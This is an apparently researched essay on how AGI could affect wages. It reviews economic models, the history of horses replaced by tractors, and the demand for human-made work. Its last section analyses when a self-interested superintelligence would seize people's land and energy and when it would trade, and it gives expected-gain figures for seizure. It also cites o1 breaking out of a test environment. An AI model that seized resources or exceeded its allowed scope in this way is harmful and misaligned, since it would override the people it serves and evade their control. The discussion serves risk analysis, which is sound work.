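In this model, automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, which increases the value of the tasks that only people can do. It also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer of those tasks. In one example with ten times as much capital as labour, wages climb until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks, then lose about 85 per cent of their value by the time machines can do 91 per cent. At that point there are more workers than the remaining human-only tasks can employ, so some workers compete with machines. Labour and capital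 are then perfect substitutes at the margin, meaning that one can replace the other at a fixed rate.

In Korinek and Suh's model, the fall takes wages back to exactly where they would be without automation. In Restrepo's model they can end up higher because of comparative advantage. Korinek and Suh assume that machines and people are equally good at every task machines can do, so their opportunity costs are the same and neither gains by specialising. If the AI unit in the example had the same opportunity costs as the person, the person's pay would end at 0.83 pairs instead of 3.3.

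Investment can delay or prevent a collapse in wages, because more capital makes human work scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in new machines. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, their formula gives wage growth of 2 per cent a year if automation takes over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages grow fastest when that share is 9 per cent. Above 18 per cent, investment can't keep up with automation and wages collapse.

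This race continues only if some tasks always remain beyond machines. Korinek and Suh also consider the case in which human tasks have a maximum complexity, as they would if the brain's computing power limited them. In that case, machines pass the maximum and wages collapse, however much people save and invest.

They simulate both cases:

- If machines take 20 years to reach full automation, wages grow slightly and then collapse before the end.
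- If it takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
- If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of harder tasks, wages collapse early but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

In the first two simulations, the final wage is a little over a third of the starting wage, while the economy eventually grows by 18 per cent a year. These simulations are illustrations, and the time to full automation is an input, which Korinek and Suh set at 5 and 20 years based on a forecast the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. They hold general productivity fixed in these runs. When they let AI speed up research, wages benefit along with the returns to everything else, as in Restrepo's extension.

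If AI can do everything people do, the case where tasks have a maximum complexity applies, unless law or custom reserves some jobs for humans, such as the priests, judges and lawmakers Korinek and Suh mention. Even a permanent supply of such jobs might not keep wages from falling. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about 10 years. After 25 years labour is no longer scarce, even though some tasks always require people. This happens because the fixed resource slows investment, and automation eventually outpaces it.

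### Why earlier technology raised average wages

In *Robot Arithmetic*, Caselli and Manning (2019) reach the more hopeful result that new technology in general is unlikely to lower wages for all workers. New technology raises the average wage if investment goods, such as machines, get cheaper relative to consumer goods, as the data show they do. Some groups may still lose. The paper's 2017 version adds that everyone can gain if workers can freely change occupation or if the winners share with the losers.

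The result compares one long-run state of the economy with another. It also assumes constant returns, perfect competition and a constant interest rate, according to *The Labour Market Impact*, a set of Bank of England slides that covers the model. The result depends largely on the constant interest rate. If a new machine increases output but the owners of capital earn no higher a rate of return than before, competition passes the gain to workers.

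This assumption is reasonable for ordinary machines. A high return attracts investment, the new machines need workers to run them, and the shortage of workers brings the return back down. If machines need no workers, that shortage no longer limits the return. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, the return on capital after full automation stays at 40 per cent a year after depreciation, ten times what savers in the model require. Caselli and Manning's theorem is therefore a good reason not to fear most new technology, but its assumptions exclude the situation that makes AGI different.

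### Who builds the AI, and who coordinates the work

The average can also hide large differences between workers. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) assume that producing AI takes human labour, including work that AI cannot do. In their model, as AI becomes more productive, the wages of the people needed to build it rise faster than national income. People whose work AI can replace earn less, because the AI they compete with keeps getting cheaper. Workers who neither compete with AI nor help produce it, such as nurses and managers, see their pay rise in line with national income.

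This model suits the period before AGI. AGI, as Restrepo defines it, could do the builders' work too, and the builders' pay would then also depend on the compute their work saved.

Models that only add up tasks leave out how people work together. In *Organizing Intelligence*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, a firm's output also depends on its size and on how well its members coordinate. A larger firm can divide the work more finely, but it loses more output to meetings and misunderstandings. The paper illustrates this with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 for coding and 1 for writing, while writers score the reverse. Coordinators score 1 for each but make a team work better. Running one copy of an AI costs 1, in the same units as wages.

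A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70. The same person, added to a team of three coders and three writers, raises the team's output from about 83 to 91 and earns 2.41. The table shows how pay changes when firms can run as many copies of an AI as they like.

| AI's abilities | Specialist's wage | Coordinator's wage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| About as good as the average person working alone, at tasks and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 |
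| Better than anyone at coding and writing, no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

If AI has average ability, nobody loses their job, but pay falls because the copies increase supply and lower the price of what everyone sells. Specialists still earn nearly three times what an AI copy costs. A coder and a writer cover each other's weaknesses, so a team of people can outperform an AI that is better than the average individual.

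Once AI is better than anyone at coding and writing, coordinators earn more than specialists because they make the AI copies more productive. But they earn only a fifth of what they did without AI. If AI instead gets so good at coordinating that firms become more productive as they grow, some coordinators lose their jobs while all specialists keep theirs. If AI becomes superhuman at both kinds of work, no coordinators have jobs, but specialists are still working. The paper does not examine what happens to specialists if AI improves further.

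Skill at managing AI would therefore be valuable only while AI was bad at managing itself. The numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism, so they can't be used to estimate how long that period would last or how much coordinators would earn.

The models' different assumptions lead to very different wages:

| Model | Main assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Restrepo | AI can do all work, compute grows without bound and nothing else is scarce | The average ends at or above its level without AI, while the labour share goes to zero |
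| Korinek and Suh, limited complexity | Machines eventually do every task as well as people | They can rise at first, then collapse before full automation |
| Korinek and Suh, unlimited complexity | Some tasks always remain for people | They keep rising if investment keeps up with automation |
| Korinek and Suh, fixed resource | Something such as minerals cannot be produced | They eventually fall, even if some tasks remain for people |
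| Caselli and Manning | The interest rate stays constant and investment goods get relatively cheaper | The average rises, though some groups may lose |
| Jackson and Kanik | Building AI takes labour that AI cannot replace | AI builders gain most and replaced workers lose |
| *Organizing Intelligence* | Output depends on how well a firm's members coordinate | Coordinators overtake specialists, until AI coordinates well too |

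## Why did comparative advantage not save the horses, and are people different?

American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960. Tractors supplied 11 per cent of the pulling power on farms in 1920 and 97 per cent in 1960 (Olmstead and Rhode 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). In England the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed (quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, The Geography of Transport Systems).

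### How engines replaced horses

For a long time new technology had been good for horses. A horse could pull about 50 times as much along a canal as in a cart. Railways put most long-distance coaches out of business, but they created so much local hauling that the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901, as *Learning more from horse employment history* recounts. Early tractors couldn't fully replace horses because they could plough but couldn't cultivate between rows of growing crops until the Farmall arrived in 1924. In 1940 more than half of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor.

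The LessWrong post gives an example of why comparative advantage was not enough to save the horses. In a day, a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles, and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer with three acres to plough can give one to the horse, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles. If that hauling earns less than the horse's upkeep for the day, the farmer does better without the horse.

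Horses took a lot of land and labour to keep. A farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, and draft animals on farms consumed the output of 22 per cent of harvested cropland. By 1944 tractors were saving American farms about 1.7 billion hours of work a year, of which 760 million had gone on caring for animals. In Noahpinion, Smith argues that human time and urban land for stables mattered more than food, because calories were getting cheaper. The farm figures support his point about time.

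Cheaper feed did help horses for a while, and so did their own falling price. By 1925 a mature horse was worth less than half as much as in 1915. But breeders had to compare that price with the cost of raising a foal. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a lasting 10 per cent fall in the ratio of price to cost reduced the share of foals in the herd by 7 to 9 per cent. Most of the decline in horses happened because breeders stopped replacing the animals that died. Slaughter played a smaller part. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms, and federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000 of them.

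### Leontief's comparison

The Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief (1979) compares workers with horses in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, an article based on his testimony to Congress. He warns that output per worker, the usual measure of productivity, can rise even as workers are being replaced. Dividing each year's harvest by a shrinking number of horses makes horses look more and more productive until farmers stop using them.

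He took the comparison further in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that lower wages can delay the replacement of workers, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor. But machines can keep improving, while there is a limit to how little a horse or a person can live on. Left to itself, the market would deal with unemployed workers as it had dealt with horses. He proposed shorter working hours, with government payments to make up the lost income, rather than higher hourly wages, which would only encourage employers to automate faster.

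Leontief's timing was wrong. American unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 but has mostly stayed far below that since. He was writing about machines that could replace anyone who follows specific instructions, and he thought creative imagination was probably beyond them, whereas AGI would be capable of it.

In 2015 the economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote that comparative advantage strongly suggests most workers will still have useful tasks, however capable robots become. The economist Brad DeLong replied in a World Economic Forum article (2015) by applying the same argument to horses. Most horses would still have useful tasks, yet the marginal horse was not worth its feed and care. DeLong asked what would happen to people without property if the same became true of the marginal human.

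### What a wage has to cover

A worker's wage can fall below the cost of upkeep because the work loses value or because upkeep gets more expensive. Tractors ran on fuel, not hay, so they did not push up the price of a horse's food. AI could push up the price of what people need if its owners can expand it using the same energy and land that produce those things.

In the designs-and-repairs example, suppose an AI unit uses 1 unit of energy an hour, a person's upkeep takes 0.5 units for each hour they work, the supply of energy is fixed, and nothing else limits the amount of AI. An hour of an AI unit's work is worth 100 designs. As long as a unit of energy costs less than that, AI owners can profit by running more AI, so they bid the price up to 100 designs. The person's upkeep then costs 50 designs an hour while their wage is still 10, so they cannot live on what they earn, even though they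 still gain from trade.

In general, let *w* be the value of an hour of a person's work and *v* the value of an hour of an AI unit's work. Let *e*ₕ be the energy the person needs and *e*ₐ the energy the AI unit needs. AI owners will pay up to *v*/*e*ₐ for a unit of energy, so the wage covers upkeep only if *w* ≥ *e*ₕ*v*/*e*ₐ, or

*w*/*v* ≥ *e*ₕ/*e*ₐ

To cover their upkeep, a person must be at least as productive, relative to the AI unit, as their relative use of resources. Here the person is a tenth as productive and uses half as much energy, so they earn only a fifth of their upkeep. Better AI increases the shortfall. If AI became twice as fast at both jobs, the person would still earn 10 designs an hour, but energy would cost 200 designs a unit and their upkeep would be 100 designs an hour.

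Scarce chips would help, because AI owners would have to spend part of the 100 designs on hardware and could not offer as much for energy. The person breaks even when energy costs 20 designs a unit, so chip owners would have to collect 80 of every 100 designs. In this example, Smith's AI-specific constraint would therefore have to be more than a mild shortage of chips.

The result is very different for someone who owns some of the energy:

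| Energy owned, in units per hour worked | Income from energy, in designs | Wage | Cost of upkeep | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 50 | −40 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 50 | 160 |

A person with 2 units an hour would live well even without working. The high energy price makes this person rich and the other destitute.

### Limits on data centres

Smith accepts this argument. He writes that if more energy were all it took to make more compute, it could make economic sense to starve people to produce more AI. He sees his examples of the Colorado River and the Indian famine as small-scale precedents. He now says the real economic danger of AI is that it might use up too much land and energy, rather than that it might take every job.

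He therefore favours legal limits on data centres, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. The original essay also suggested taxing the owners of AI.

Either policy could work in the example. With a fixed supply of energy, a tax of 80 designs on each unit AI uses would leave AI owners willing to pay only 20 for the energy itself. The person's upkeep would then cost 10 designs, equal to their wage. A cap could lower the price just as far by leaving more energy for other uses. The tax has the advantage of raising 80 designs per unit, which the government could give to people who own nothing. Under a cap, that money would go to whoever held the right to run a data centre, unless the government sold those rights.

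Smith thinks most governments would act before people starved, and that AI owners with robot armies probably wouldn't overthrow those governments. He also doubts such laws will be needed, because turning energy into compute is expensive and difficult. But food and fuel trade across borders, so a limit in one country would protect its people less if data centres elsewhere could still bid up prices.

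### Barnett's forecast

Matthew Barnett (2025) sets out the case for very low wages in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He assumes that AGI can replace human workers in every task, and he models output as

*Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ*W*ᶜ

where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour (both human and AI), *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land or anything else that investment cannot increase. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling labour, capital and land together doubles output. If land stays fixed, doubling the other two less than doubles output, and each worker adds less than before.

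Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, output grows about 500-fold, so output per worker halves and wages halve with it. If better technology doubled the output from the same inputs over that period, wages would end up where they started. Whether wages fall therefore depends on whether technology improves fast enough to make up for the shortage of land.

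Barnett thinks better technology might keep human wages up for many years, since AGI would speed up research. The main danger early on is that AI workers multiply faster than the railways, factories and other equipment they need. In the long run he expects wages to fall anyway, because technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply the output from the same inputs by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

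Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth on limited land pushed wages down to subsistence. They could not stay below it, because hunger reduced the number of workers and wages rose again. But if AI can do all the work, hunger no longer creates a shortage of labour. Wages can then keep falling to the cost of running an AI, which may need much less energy than a person to do the same work.

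He guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These estimates are his own judgement, not results from the model, which has no dates in it. He says the estimates allow for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer to hire people, and distrust of AI managers.

Restrepo's model gives a different answer because compute and human skill are its only scarce inputs. If energy is scarce too, workers who move to his AI-free zone have to take some energy with them. In the example, each worker there would use energy worth 50 designs an hour to AI owners outside, and would produce goods worth only 2.5 designs.

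Restrepo expects AGI to ease such shortages, while Barnett's long-run forecast assumes that it eventually stops easing them. Both could be right, but about different periods.

### What people have that horses lacked

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, while AI is not a perfect substitute for people. If an engine is 100 times better than a horse at everything, neither gains by specialising. AI might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, in which case people and AI would gain from dividing the work. Tabarrok notes that even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other. In *You are not a horse*, the economist Brian Albrecht likewise argues that comparing people to horses depends on assuming perfect substitution.

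But imperfect substitution doesn't guarantee a living wage. In the example, AI is 100 times better than a person at designs but only 10 times better at repairs, yet the person still cannot pay for their energy. Early tractors were also much better at some farm jobs than at others, which delayed the decline of horses but didn't prevent it. Tabarrok himself accepts that wages could fall even as people produce more, if the price of what they make falls faster than their output rises.

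His other arguments are about productivity and demand. Food is far cheaper than it used to be, but farmers still earn a living because tractors let each of them grow much more. Horses can't drive tractors, which is a real difference, although they did benefit from technology that people operated, such as canals. The outcome for people depends on whether technology that helps them work improves as fast as technology that replaces them. In a simple model sketched in the comments on *Learning more from horse employment history*, human labour eventually becomes obsolete if the first kind improves by 1 or 2 per cent a year and the second by more than 10.

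People are also more versatile than horses. The economist John Horton thinks horses did badly because they were so specialised that they could only push and pull. A person who loses one job can learn another. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine for one kind of work will make people unemployable, but it is much less reassuring about AGI, which could learn the new job too.

Unlike horses, people buy things. Tabarrok expects the owners of AI and the buyers of its cheap products to spend their extra income partly on things that people make, which would raise wages without government help. But someone without property or a decent wage has little to spend, and AI owners can also spend their money on more energy and chips. Tabarrok acknowledges a version of this risk, in which AI-made status goods in virtual worlds absorb most of people's income.

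Ownership offers stronger protection, because it does not depend on what a person's work is worth. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even if wages collapse, partly because people also earn income from investments. That income comes from markets, but it depends on laws that establish who owns what and protect owners from losing it. Barnett warns in his earlier essay that people could eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. People who own nothing would need welfare or charity.

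Votes are a purely political protection. People can use them to secure incomes that no employer would pay and laws that limit what data centres use. Leontief wrote in 1979 that human beings "are not horses; they can reason", and that they can vote. In 1983 he suggested that if horses had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress could have put all 20 million unemployed horses out to pasture, perhaps by declaring them necessary for national defence and adding the cost to the military budget.

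## Would a taste for human-made goods and services keep labour valuable?

A farmer did not care whether a horse or a tractor ploughed the field, but someone who buys a concert ticket may care a great deal whether the singer is a person. If so, a robot singer with the same voice is not a perfect substitute for a human one.

In *What will be scarce?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas calls goods and services whose value depends partly on a person's involvement the "relational sector". He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts. A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of it. Speaking with the economist Philip Trammell on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2026, Imas gave the example of a doctor. AI could fill in the insurance forms and call the drug companies, and patients could still pay extra for a person to explain the diagnosis and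 support them. He added that his argument works only if replacing the person makes the result less valuable in enough jobs.

Imas bases his forecast on how spending changes as people get richer. In 1900 about 40 per cent of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 per cent do. Food became cheap and people could eat only so much, so they spent more on manufactured goods and then on services. He cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), who estimate that rising incomes explain over three-quarters of such shifts. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap is wider for restaurants, entertainment and education.

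But until now most of these services have needed people because no machine could do the work, so we can't tell from the figures how much customers wanted human company and how much they wanted a cooked meal or an educated child. Imas's Starbucks example is a better test, because machines can already make coffee. The company automated more of the work in its cafes, decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas per store.

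Imas expects labour's share of income to stay substantial, at least in rich countries, even if it shrinks.

### A mild taste for human work

Trammell explains how the labour share could even rise in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), although he expects it to fall. He supposes that a person's satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + (1 − *e*⁻ᴸ)

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods per person and *L* is the amount of human work. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, and human work can add at most 1. People could therefore live well without any human work. But machine output can grow without limit, while there is never more than one worker per person, so we can hold *L* at 1.

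One more unit of machine goods then adds 10*e*⁻ᴷ to satisfaction, and one more unit of human work adds *e*⁻¹, or 0.37. Prices are proportional to these amounts, because otherwise people could gain by buying less of one and more of the other. Total spending is the sum of each price times its quantity.

| Machine goods per person (*K*) | Price of a unit of machine goods | Spending on machine goods | Spending on human work | Labour's share of spending |
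|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.71 | 0.37 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

When machine output doubles from 1 to 2, its price falls by 63 per cent, so total spending on it drops by about a quarter. People already have nearly enough of everything except human work, though they like human work no more than before. Pay also rises in terms of machine goods, from a tenth of a unit per unit of human work in the first row to about 5.5 units in the third.

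Human work is also a luxury in this model. When *K* is 5, people with less than about 38 per cent of the average budget buy only machine goods. Someone with an average budget spends about half of it on human work, and the very rich spend about five-sixths.

Trammell thinks standard growth models understate the possibility that a taste for human-made goods and services will keep labour valuable, because they treat all goods as a single "output". In those models, labour keeps its share only if making new machines requires people. In his example, machines can build all the other machines without people, but labour's share still rises because customers want human work for its own sake.

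### Why the labour share could fall anyway

The shift to human work happens only if people eventually want no more of what machines can provide, and some wants may have no limit. Trammell's example is a philanthropist who wants to create as many happy artificial minds as possible and values each new one as much as the last. Suppose machine output used this way is always worth 0.1 per unit, so its price never falls below that. Labour's share then peaks at about 44 per cent, and falls to 27 per cent when *K* is 10 and 3.5 per cent when *K* is 100. A much longer life, or research into new products, could have a similar effect.

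People with such wants also have more reason to save. On Patel's podcast, Trammell argued that they would eventually own most of the wealth, and their tastes would then determine what the economy produced. Imas replied that great industrialists have usually spent their fortunes in the end, on libraries for example, because they want other people's admiration. Patel thought they spent them because they knew they would die.

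Contests can also absorb machine output. In a lawsuit or an arms race, success depends on having more than the other side, so both may keep spending even when neither gains. If doubling everyone's military equipment halves the value of each unit, defence keeps a constant share of spending, and labour can never receive nearly all spending. If the larger force almost always wins, defence's share can keep growing. Legal spending might shrink if, beyond some point, more lawyers no longer affected the verdict.

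Like human work, minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts and patented products will stay scarce, and they could all take a larger share of spending. According to Forethought, mining makes up 1.2 per cent of US GDP, while arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. Imas's relational sector is much larger than the arts. He counts nearly 50 million Americans working in areas such as education, care and hospitality, but many of their customers may care only about the result.

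Trammell's most general argument is that people keep inventing things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on songs. A thousand years later, singers receive almost none of that money, because people now also want cars and smartphones. Similarly, original Coca-Cola's share of US soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, as other companies kept introducing new drinks.

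In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argues that today's rich households are a poor guide to the future because they have more money to spend on the same range of products, whereas growth also adds new products. Imas instead attributes the artisans' past loss of customers to poverty. Most households were too poor to turn down a cheap machine-made shirt, and demand for artisans' work may return once machine-made goods cost almost nothing. This may explain what happened to weavers, but not why people hundreds of times richer than their medieval ancestors still spend so little on live performers.

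Time spent with people also has an opportunity cost. In another version of his model, Trammell writes satisfaction as

*u* = (1 − *L*)*N*(1 − *e*⁻ᴷ) + *L*

where *L* is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human performances or services, and *N* is the quality of what machines offer. If all of that time would give 1 unit of satisfaction with people and 2 with machines, nobody chooses people, even when the ticket is free. Wages for such work could then fall to zero along with the labour share.

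### Can compute make up for the human touch?

Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. In defence, he imagines an AI therapist that copies the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. In his model, human therapists might keep their jobs, but the cost of the compute needed to match them would cap their pay.

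In Trammell's first example, pay has no such ceiling, because machine goods never replace what human work provides. Restrepo's view is more convincing for medicine, where most patients mainly want to get well, than for sport. People spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, though computers play better, and Trammell accepts that even enormous spending on AI might never produce entertainment people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen.

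Trammell's forecast is about labour's share of income, not about wages. He thinks wages will rise under the simplest models. A high labour share would not guarantee good pay for the typical worker, because a few star entertainers could receive most of it.

### What people pay for human work

People often say they prefer human work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants rated the same paintings or music lower when they believed a machine had made them. In a study described by Columbia Business School, participants valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent lower than art labelled as human-made.

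The preference can disappear when people have to act on it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as either human or AI writing. Readers rated the story lower when it was labelled as AI writing, but they spent as long reading it and would pay as much to finish it. Afterwards, almost 40 per cent said they would have paid less for an AI story, according to Abel and Johnson's summary of the study.

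Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. People designed some of the games by directing an AI coding agent, and AI designed the others alone. In the first of three studies, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game for at least a minute, against 37 cents for a game designed by an amateur. Games designed by professionals from creative industries fell in between. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers did not know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. The 0.8-cent difference could be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference either.

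This is good evidence against a general preference for products with a human designer. But the buyers never met the designers, and Conlon and Schwardmann caution that the result may not hold for music and books, or when the buyer knows the maker.

In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for physical art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and that of an AI-made print by 21 per cent. People may therefore pay for a connection to a particular artist but not care whether a person designed a game that anyone can copy. Such a preference would favour employment in one respect, because one craftsperson can't make one-off pieces for a million customers.

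The evidence on services is mixed, and much of it comes from surveys. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China* (2026), 1,034 members of the public and 826 health workers chose between hypothetical consultations. Both groups disliked chatbots working alone, and the public rated seeing a doctor in person highest when everything else was equal. But in practice an AI consultation might be much cheaper or better. The choices also don't show whether people wanted human contact or trusted a doctor's judgement more.

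In the survey *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), the median participant would pay $8.99 a month for an AI agent to help with work but only $2 for one that offered emotional and mental health support. This fits Imas's view of care, but the survey did not ask what people would pay a human for the same help. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) provides evidence against a preference for human advice. Some of the 572 participants in its experiment talked with ChatGPT or another person about how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice, though neither adviser changed how much they gave.

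Taxi passengers already choose between human drivers and driverless cars. Rani Molla reported in *As the race for autonomy heats up* (2025) that driverless Waymo rides in San Francisco cost 41 per cent more on average than Lyft rides and 31 per cent more than Uber rides. The price-comparison app Obi later put the difference at 12 to 27 per cent. Some passengers may have paid for the novelty, but the lack of a driver did not stop them from paying more.

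## Would a superintelligence trade with people or take what they have?

Someone who wants a taxi ride has to pay or go without, because the law protects the driver. A superintelligence acting for itself might be able to take what it wanted. Some people argue that it would trade anyway, because however capable it became, people would still have a comparative advantage in something and it could gain by buying from them. Since it couldn't buy anything from people it had killed or left to starve, they conclude that it would keep humanity alive and leave people the land and energy they need for their work.

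Even if people keep a comparative advantage, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would trade with them rather than take what they have, because their land and energy would also be worth something to it.

### Earth's share of the sunlight

In 2024, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty to stop anyone building a superintelligence, gave the best-known reply to the argument that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Some people who want AI development to go faster make that argument. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that builds a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so the AI would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy if it left a hole for Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but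 that doesn't mean he would give it to you, and Yudkowsky argues that the same is true of the AI and Earth's sunlight.

Yudkowsky compares people trying to buy the sunlight from a superintelligence to someone trying to sell Arnault a biscuit for $77. Even if the biscuit were worth $77 to Arnault, he could buy the same one elsewhere for less. To earn the sunlight, people would have to use it to produce more of what the AI values than the AI could produce with it. The theory of comparative advantage doesn't imply that they could.

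The reply applies only to an AI that gives human welfare no weight. An AI that cared about people even slightly might well leave the hole, because it would lose so little energy by doing so. Yudkowsky accepts this, but points out that the size of the solar system would then hardly matter, since the bodies of eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He thinks the hard part is making an AI that cares at all.

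Yudkowsky also assumes that at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. He argues that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its makers would count it as a failure and build another, because companies want AI that keeps going when a problem is hard. His example is OpenAI's o1, which in a 2024 hacking test found that its target had failed to start, so it broke into the surrounding system and started the target itself. This is evidence that o1 persists at a task, but not that it would want unlimited energy. His point that companies would replace an AI with modest wants is stronger, because people would be safe only if every superintelligence had modest wants.

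### When trade beats seizure

Ricardo compares trading with not trading. In his example, England can trade cloth for Portuguese wine or make both itself, but it can't take the vineyards. The LessWrong post about horses notes that they never traded with their owners, because they had no way to refuse.

The post also corrects Yudkowsky's claim that Ricardo's law doesn't imply Europeans could get richer by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land. The law does imply that trade could make the Europeans richer than they would be without it, but it doesn't determine whether taking the land could make them richer still.

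A self-interested AI would choose trade only if

*G* ≥ *pV* − *C*

where *G* is what it gains from trade, *p* is the chance that an attempt at seizure succeeds, *V* is the value to the AI of what it would take, and *C* is the cost of fighting. Both sides of the inequality count gains over leaving people alone. The cost of fighting includes any damage to the AI's own equipment and any punishment that people could inflict later, if the two sides kept dealing with each other.

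Comparative advantage shows only that *G* is above zero. That is enough to make trade better than attack when *pV* is no greater than *C*, but in that case the AI would have no reason to attack even without trade.

In the designs-and-repairs example, an AI unit uses 1 unit of energy an hour to make 100 designs, and a person's upkeep takes half a unit for each hour they work. Suppose each person owns that half unit. The AI could take it and make 50 designs. If it instead buys repairs from the person at 1.1 designs each, it gains 4.5 designs an hour. The table gives two cases, with all amounts in designs per hour of human work.

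| | Trade wins | Seizure wins |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that seizure succeeds (*p*) | 50% | 90% |
| Value of the person's energy (*V*) | 50 | 50 |
| Cost of fighting (*C*) | 22 | 5 |
| Expected gain from seizure (*pV* − *C*) | 3 | 40 |
| Gain from trade (*G*) | 4.5 | 4.5 |

In the first case, trade prevents an attack. Without it, the AI would attack for an expected gain of 3 designs. But trade has this effect only when the expected gain from seizure is between 0 and 4.5 designs. In the second case, even if people cut their price to the minimum of 0.2 designs, raising the AI's gain from trade to 9, the AI would still do far better by attacking.

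The AI in the second case would not even keep people as slaves. An hour of human repairs would let it make 10 more designs, but it could make 50 with the energy needed to keep the person alive.

A more capable AI is less likely to gain more from trade than from seizure. If the AI became twice as fast at both jobs, the person's energy would be worth 100 designs, but the AI's gain from trade would stay at 4.5 because its opportunity cost of a repair would still be 2 designs. In the first case, the expected gain from seizure would then rise from 3 to 28, unless fighting also became riskier or more expensive. Some proposals would give AIs more to gain from peace, for example by granting them property and contract rights.

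The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong made an early version of this argument in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, the post about hamburgers and cat videos. He imagines a person who can make a hundred videos a day, in a world that lasts only one day. He concludes that the AI would try to take the person's energy even with one chance in fifty thousand of success. That figure seems too low. The AI could make 50,000 videos with the person's million joules, so at those odds it could expect to gain one video, worth 20 joules. By trading all day it would save 1,000 joules. If fighting uses no energy, seizure is better than trade only when the chance of success is above one in a thousand. The AI would still attempt seizure when it was very unlikely to succeed, so Armstrong's general conclusion stands.

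He also explains why countries so often trade with weaker neighbours instead of invading them. Few countries are better than their neighbours at everything, and none by as wide a margin as a superintelligence might have over people. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which a war damages and an occupier struggles to use. Governments also dislike risk, rarely plan far ahead, and have to persuade their own citizens. A superintelligence might share the dislike of risk, but it would have no citizens to persuade and may have little use for a captured workforce.

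The size of the solar system gives a superintelligence one reason not to fight people for Earth. If Earth's sunlight were worth only 4.5 parts in ten billion of its income, a war with even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would not be worth starting. But a new superintelligence would start out on Earth, where people's energy and materials would be a large share of what it could reach. Leaving people alone could also be risky for it, since they might build a rival AI.

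### Producing and taking

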